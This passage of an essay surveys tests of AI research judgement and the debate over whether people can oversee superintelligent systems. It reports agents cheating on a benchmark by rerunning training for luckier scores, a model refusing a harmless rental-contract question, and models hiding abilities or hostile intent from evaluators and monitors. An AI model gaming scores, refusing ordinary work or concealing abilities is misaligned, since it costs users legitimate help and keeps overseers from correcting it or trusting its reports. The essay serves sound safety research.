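A model that judges better than the experts loses a point whenever it is right and the expert is wrong, just as a student with the right answer does when an exam's answer key is wrong. Whether this would matter for TASTE depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes.

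Suppose the researchers share an opinion about each pair, and each of them independently follows it 87 per cent of the time. Two researchers will then agree in 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77 per cent, of cases, as they did in TASTE. If the shared opinion is wrong on a fraction *s* of the pairs, a judge who always knows the better proposal will score

0.87 × (1 − *s*) + 0.13 × *s*.

With *s* = 0, this perfect judge scores 87 per cent and easily beats the researchers. If the shared opinion is wrong on more than about 14 per cent of pairs, the perfect judge scores lower than they do. If it is wrong on 36 per cent, the perfect judge scores 60 per cent, the same as Fable 5.

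Fable 5 is very unlikely to have been a better judge than the researchers, because it changed its view when someone swapped the order of the proposals, which a better judge would not do. The low scores of current models therefore probably reflect poor judgement of proposals. However, the test will become harder to interpret if models improve, since a model whose score levelled off at 75 per cent might be slightly worse than the researchers or much better.

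It matters how often researchers' shared opinions are wrong. Kanke describes two linked studies that give some reason for concern. In the first, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human ones, without knowing which were which. In the second, researchers carried out the ideas, and the advantage of the model's ideas disappeared.

### Forecasting results

Finished experiments allow a more direct test, because predictions can be checked against known results. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a real paper's abstract, one with altered findings. The models picked the real version 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for the neuroscientists. Some of this gap may not reflect foresight, because the altered findings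 may have read less naturally than the originals, which would help a model trained to predict text.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared how well language models and human experts could predict which of two ideas for improving AI had done better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on earlier results and given a tool for finding papers was right 64 per cent of the time, while human experts were right 49 per cent of the time. Leading models without the special training did no better than guessing, so general intelligence was not enough to give them this ability. The experts' result suggests that *s* in the formula above could be large, at least where "better" means a higher score.

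Models did much worse in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into forecasting questions for six models. GPT-5.4 was right 79 per cent of the time when it was told about an advance and asked which of four approaches would achieve it. But when asked whether an advance would happen at all, every model was right close to 50 per cent of the time. The models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, by an average of more than nine months for GPT-5.4.

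The yes-or-no result may reflect forecasting ability less than it appears to. GPT-5.4 also scored about 50 per cent on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. The questions are also very narrow. One asked whether a method would show, by December 2025, that a particular type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening certain side effects. GPT-5.4 said no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That is sensible for most questions of this kind, but Wu and colleagues had built theirs from findings that did appear and altered versions of them. The scores also don't show whether experts would have done better.

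### Research that has a score

People no longer judge research ideas better than AI does when the ideas can be tried quickly and scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the results.

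Each failure had three to five public tests. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. Results of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of only 0.34, and a zero on any test makes the whole score zero. This discourages methods that fix one test and neglect the rest. The agents never saw the test questions, and a further test remained hidden from them entirely.

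For comparison, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours developing a method. Each had worked in AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 per cent. The best methods also improved behaviour on the hidden tests and on larger models. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. In an earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents also beat human researchers at improving weak-to-strong training.

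The researchers had only one attempt, however, and could not see their method's score and revise it, while the agents' winning result was the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would score about 8 points too high. Picking the best result therefore exaggerates the agents' performance, but by too little to explain the result for deception. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

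The experiment's safeguards show why tests need to be chosen carefully. A method was supposed to fail if it damaged the model's general abilities, but the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. All ten winning methods passed, even though they all made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by training the same model again in the hope of a luckier score.

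Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the choice of experiments from the skill of running them. A person or a model decided what to try on each of eight AI research tasks, and the same AI programmer carried out the experiments for everyone. The measure was

computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. A model that gets there in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was faster than the experts but by an uncertain amount.

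Differences between the tasks may partly explain why TasteVal's results differ from TASTE's. In TasteVal, somebody else had already chosen the problem, each experiment returned a score that helped to choose the next one, and a poor choice wasted only a few hours. Judges of proposals get no such feedback, and a poor choice can waste months.

### Choosing the question

Models seem to be weaker when they also have to choose the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared their work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

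Kanke gave six models a recent paper on language processing and had them propose five small experiments, rank them and forecast the results. Another model then ran every experiment. A jury of AI models that had seen the results judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. The experiment that a model ranked first was the most valuable of its five more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the one the model had written down first. So the models could produce worthwhile ideas without being much good at choosing between them. However, these findings still rest on the AI jury's opinion of which experiments were valuable.

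Other researchers have tested models' judgment against what happened later. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored models' proposals by how closely they matched what scientists in the same field published the following year, and the models fell well short. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest, and they did badly at that too. Neither measure is very satisfactory, because *IdeaTaste* would give no credit to a proposal that nobody else thought of, even if it was the best idea of the year, and fashionable papers gather citations whether or not they are right. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that their own measure is flawed.

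On present evidence, experienced researchers are better than AI models at predicting which proposals other experienced researchers will prefer. This does not establish whether they are better at picking the research that turns out to matter, which would be expensive to test. The human-written proposals behind TASTE were for four-month projects by one or two people, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that scale, carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would take between 17 and 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. A laboratory could instead run a short pilot of both proposals in each pair, as Kanke did with experiments of at most 45 minutes, but this would favour ideas that show results early. Somebody would also have to decide which of two successful projects was more worth doing.

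## The dispute over whether people can oversee systems far above them

Experiments on oversight need a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, such as an expert, an answer key or a proof checker. There may be no such check for most of the work of a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly everything. Researchers disagree about whether people could oversee it anyway.

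Eliezer Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving argued about this for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving helped invent debate as a method for overseeing AI, was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and then co-founded Resolution, which works on superalignment, meaning making a superintelligence do what people intend. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), the two began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky first said that superalignment is beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors", and Irving raised his hand high to show strong disagreement.

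Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, and it leaves open that a more careful civilisation could oversee systems far above it. The claim therefore doesn't rest on the old argument that only an equal can recognise intelligence, and the fact that answers are often easier to check than to find doesn't refute it.

### How much Irving concedes

Yudkowsky set out his premises with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level and may pass it quickly, as it did in Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. They also think a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones, so they expect that building one with anything like current methods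 would end in human extinction.

If they are right, overseers will get little practice on systems near their own level, and they could be unable to recover from an early mistake with a stronger one. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules decide who won. General-purpose models have not surpassed people in every area at once, and the best of them still agreed with experts about research proposals only slightly more often than chance.

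Irving accepts much of this. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, also in August 2026, Irving said that the time to slow AI development down was now, and that none of the oversight methods in use definitely works at scale. Irving expects something like a phase shift when systems pass human ability, after which people can no longer tell whether the training rewards the right behaviour. All the evidence that a method works comes from before that shift.

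Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without racist remarks, but when they then taught it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. The interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that far more capable models would surely carry a rule over from questions to poems. Irving replied that a current Claude model had just refused to discuss a rental contract because it mistook the question for some kind of cyberattack. Both stories show models applying a rule wrongly in a new situation, but a person noticed each error at once, and the dispute is about errors that nobody would notice.

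Irving also argues that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month could still learn to carry out a plan that takes years. A long plan can consist of short steps, so a model that can write the plan in a week and complete each step in a week may be able to carry out all of it. An overseer who approved the steps one at a time could miss the overall plan.

Irving thinks the leading companies' approach could work, although nobody has a strong argument that it will. The companies train models to have a good character, have them help supervise their own training, and watch them closely for bad behaviour. If a perfectly behaved superintelligence could travel back in time and supervise its own training, the result would probably be fine. In reality, a weaker model has to guide a stronger one, and nobody knows whether the weaker model's good behaviour will carry over to the stronger one.

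Irving hopes that, before superintelligent systems exist, research can show whether people can oversee them. Companies experiment on their most advanced models, which are still not superintelligent. Resolution wants to add small experiments designed to reproduce one expected obstacle, and mathematical models of what a superintelligent system could do. For example, AI models in current experiments can argue back and forth for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can debate for hours. A mathematical model can describe debates longer than today's systems can sustain.

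Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which says debate would ensure that training rewards what people want, given three other things: a guarantee that training explores the model's possible behaviour well enough, a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the obfuscated arguments problem still has no good solution. The prover-estimator method avoids it only for arguments that stay sound when a few of their parts are wrong. Good human input, in turn, depends on how good people's judgement is.

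### When nobody can supply the right answer

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks that current models are mostly well aligned and that the hard part is still to come. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine to reaching the Moon to settling P versus NP, an open question in computer science. Hubinger thinks alignment could still prove as hard as reaching the Moon.

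When a person can read a transcript of a model's work and see what went wrong, developers have ground truth to work from, so they can fix the fault and try again. With a system smarter than its overseers, the work may be too complicated to follow and the faults too subtle to notice, which would stop this cycle. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that this had not happened yet, and that although some transcripts were very long, none was beyond human understanding.

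That claim is harder to make a year later. The main problem for METR's investigators at OpenAI was that they had too much to read, as Hubinger had described. But specialists accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone understood it.

Hubinger also suggests how Irving's phase shift might happen. A language model can play many characters, including its own guess at how a superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays that part badly, so training on difficult tasks selects other characters, such as the robots of science fiction. Once a model can play it well, training may start to select it. If that character is hostile, it could be much better at concealment than the misbehaving models of 2025, which tended to write down their bad intentions in their reasoning. This is an argument about what training would select, and nobody has yet observed the change in an experiment.

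Hubinger's remedies are meant to restore the missing ground truth. One is to build model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault to test whether a method finds it. Another is to look inside the network. Hubinger argues that a more capable model can put on a better act in a test, but it isn't clear that it can get better at not thinking about what it is hiding. The evidence so far is mixed. Wen's detector worked on planted misbehaviour but hardly at all on the kind that RLHF produced. This is also a reason for caution about model organisms, because a planted fault may differ from one that arises by itself.

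Paul Christiano, who helped invent both RLHF and debate, is more pessimistic about the timing. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development didn't slow. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models. After that, he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

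The word "single" leaves some room. Suppose that there are three approaches, each with a 40 per cent chance of working. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78.

If all three depend on the same thing, such as whether good behaviour survives the phase shift, the chance could still be 40 per cent. People would also have to know which of the three was working, or they might rely on one that wasn't.

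Patel summarizes the hope that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. Hubinger supports giving them as much of the research as possible, but doubts that this removes the need for people. Someone first has to make sure that the AI systems doing the research are trustworthy, which may require solving part of the problem they are supposed to solve. People who haven't worked on the hard questions also won't be able to tell the systems what to look for or how well they are doing.

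### An evaluator who cannot tell two systems apart

Some of the dispute is about what an evaluator could establish even in principle. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, treats every judge, human or machine, as something that sorts what it sees into classes. Two inputs *s* and *t* fall into the same class for an evaluator A if A perceives them as identical,

P_A(*s*) = P_A(*t*),

and any verdict that A bases on what it perceives must then be the same for both.

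Take a tester who can run programs but knows nothing about security, and three programs.

| Program | Runs | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |

This tester puts programs 2 and 3 in the same class. Suppose two AI systems take a test in which they comment on each program. The first can't recognise security holes, while the second can but hides it. Both report that program 1 crashes and that the other two run, and the tester gives both full marks. Asking more questions won't help, because the second system can always work out what the first would answer.

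A third system that can't tell a crash from a working program has to give programs 1 and 3 the same answer, and the tester will see that one of the answers is wrong. So a test can show that a system draws at least the distinctions its evaluator draws. It can't show that the system draws no others, because a system can ignore a difference it detects. Mahran proves this in general, for tests that cover every case.

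Mahran also describes the most demanding test of this kind, the echo test, in which the evaluator sends a message and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that message. A system that fails has missed a difference the evaluator can see. The test is therefore useless for catching a system that hides its strength, because honest weak systems will fail it and a strong system posing as the evaluator's equal will pass.

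A second tester could help, such as a security specialist who looks for holes but never runs the programs. This specialist would put programs 1 and 2 in one class and program 3 in another, so together the two testers could tell all three apart, although neither could alone. A new evaluator adds something only if it separates inputs that the others confuse. But even these two testers would learn only that both AI systems treat programs 2 and 3 alike. They couldn't tell which system was unable to see the difference and which was unwilling to mention it.

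The proof assumes that the hidden system can imitate a weaker one exactly, and Mahran leaves aside whether it could compute what the weaker one would say. Real models have learned to copy a weaker model's results only approximately, which leaves traces. Evaluators can also do more than ask questions. Other researchers have exposed hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt the concealment and bring the ability back. The theory is also about telling things apart, which is less than being good at something, since a program that only copies its input passes the echo test.

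It also matters what counts as the evaluator. A person who can't tell a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an invalid one can do so with Lean's kernel, and Mahran's definitions allow a system and its tools to count as one judge. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out people checking the work of a stronger system. It does undermine one argument for safety, in which a company tests whether a model can do something dangerous, finds that it can't, and releases it. A company that has only watched the model's behaviour has to assume that the model performed as well as it could.

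### Whether the last judge has to be a person

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, reach a stronger conclusion, that AI systems which serve human purposes can't do without human judgement. They start from a problem that Turing worked on in the 1930s. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, including the statement that the rules are consistent. Turing's response was to add that statement as a new axiom. If L₀ is the original system, then

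L₁ = L₀ + "L₀ is consistent", L₂ = L₁ + "L₁ is consistent",

and so on, past all the finite stages and beyond. If somebody chooses the stages well, every true statement that a checkable property holds for all whole numbers becomes provable at one of them. But the stages beyond the finite ones need labels, called ordinal notations, and no mechanical test can always tell which labels are valid. Turing used the word "ingenuity" for working within the rules and "intuition" for recognising a valid way to extend them.

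Li and colleagues see the same divide in oversight. A monitor that reads an AI system's records is following rules. If a run that is faithful to its goal and one that isn't could leave exactly the same record, no monitor that reads only the record can be right about both. Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help. For example, a reference in a scientific paper looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so a reader has to search the literature to find out. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor" for the point where such outside information enters.

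This is hard to dispute, but it also applies to people. A professor who reads only the paper can't tell a real reference from an invented one, but a program with access to a library catalogue can. The argument from records shows that outside information is needed, but not who must supply it. Turing's result doesn't settle that either, unless people can reliably recognise valid labels where no machine could, and nobody has shown that they can.

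Another of their results is that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether it will keep its goal forever. This follows from Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. People can still prove things about a particular system, as programmers did for the seL4 operating-system kernel. The researchers still conclude, sensibly, that people should check systems while they run, and they calculate how often. If each step is right with probability *p*, given that the earlier ones were, all *L* steps are right with probability at least *p*^*L*. For *p* = 0.95, this bound stays above one half for up to 13 steps.

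A task of 100 steps would then need eight checks. If each check repairs 99 per cent of the faulty stretches it meets, the chance that a fault gets past at least one of them is under 4 per cent. The 99 per cent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With 37 per cent instead, the score of Shi's unaided raters on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the upper limit on the chance of failure rises to

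1 − (0.513 + 0.487 × 0.37)⁸ ≈ 0.95.

Those questions were unusually hard and the raters weren't repairing anything, so the figure isn't a forecast. It does show that scheduled human checks are of little use unless the people doing them are good at checking.

Li and colleagues base their case for keeping people at the root on authority. They consider only systems that exist to serve human purposes, and for those, some person or institution must have the authority to set and change the goal. They give the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that a discounted fare could be claimed after the trip. Air Canada's defence was that the blame for the wrong advice lay with the chatbot and not with the company. A tribunal disagreed and held the company responsible, but not on the grounds that its staff judge fares better than a chatbot does. People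 would keep this kind of authority even if machines did all the measuring and checking, and even if they used it badly.

### Human values by definition

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind give people a stronger claim to set the standard. They describe people as "definitionally accurate" about human values. If no human would endorse an AI system's action, even after careful thought in good conditions, the action doesn't accord with human values, however clever the system is.

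This resembles Proudfoot's reading of Turing, which holds that the average interrogator can't be wrong in general about what seems intelligent. The idea is more plausible here because what people value depends on people, unlike whether a bridge will stand. If a patient wants above all to stay alert, no doctor is a better authority on that wish, though the patient can still be quite wrong about which drug would help.

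A commenter called Charlie objected that people don't have direct access to a fixed truth about their values. Their answers vary with context, and the order in which they read arguments can change their conclusions. They sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection, and might even prefer the verdict of a non-human process. Bridgers replied for the group that "accuracy" had been a misleading word, and that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even when that information is hard to get from them. Tired or hurried people, for example, can misreport what they care about.

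To get better information, Bridgers suggested a procedure for writing an AI system's constitution, the document that sets out how the system should behave. Carefully chosen people would discuss a series of questions, and an AI system would turn their answers into a draft, with examples of what the draft would mean in practice. The people would then criticise the draft, and the system could point out where their criticisms contradicted what they had said earlier.

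Charlie thought developers should have AI learn a notion of human values that holds up despite people's inconsistency, rather than try to make people more accurate, partly because snap judgements may be among the things that make us human. Charlie also argued that a committee reviewing an AI system's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict. If the predictions were accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Charlie added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's reasoning.

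Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know whether an AI's predictions of a committee's verdicts were accurate. Checking would require some human input, and more as people's values changed. This seems right, though the input could be fairly small. If a real committee's verdict matched the AI's prediction on all 300 randomly chosen decisions, people could be fairly sure that mismatches were rarer than one in a hundred, as long as the AI couldn't tell which decisions the committee would see.

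Charlie's point about manipulation is weaker. A perfect prediction of Wen's raters would reproduce their approval of wrong answers. An AI system that could consult a predicted committee as often as it liked could try thousands of wordings until the committee approved one. A predicted committee would need protection from persuasion just as a real one would.

### What each side would count as evidence

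Good behaviour by today's models does little to settle the dispute for any of them. Irving counts it as a little positive evidence, but it comes from systems that people can still judge. It should count for even less on Yudkowsky's premises, because a method that fails only with a superintelligence would seem to work until somebody built one.

Irving wants a case where a particular obstacle defeats one method and another method overcomes it, first on paper or in a small experiment and then on a company's own models. A proof that some form of oversight works against even a simplified superintelligence would be a start, but Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently give one. Hubinger would put most weight on testing a whole training procedure in advance on models in which researchers had planted faults. Either kind of result could mislead if the simplified system or the planted fault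 left out something that matters in the real one.

Mahran's theory predicts that if a model keeps hiding an ability however its evaluators question it, questioning it harder won't expose the ability more often, but a judge who can draw finer distinctions will sometimes expose it. Laboratories could test this now. If harder questioning worked as well as using a more discerning judge, the theory would be a poor guide to real models. The claim that people are the source of human values is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments could measure how stable people's considered answers are, and so how much guidance an AI system could get from them.

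Testing Yudkowsky's opening claim requires a different kind of evidence, because a proof that an oversight method works would not show that existing institutions will use it. OpenAI, for instance, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' misgivings. If companies delayed a profitable system because of a warning they couldn't yet confirm, that would be some evidence against Yudkowsky. Christiano, who is closer to Irving on much of the research, told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not yet mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond.
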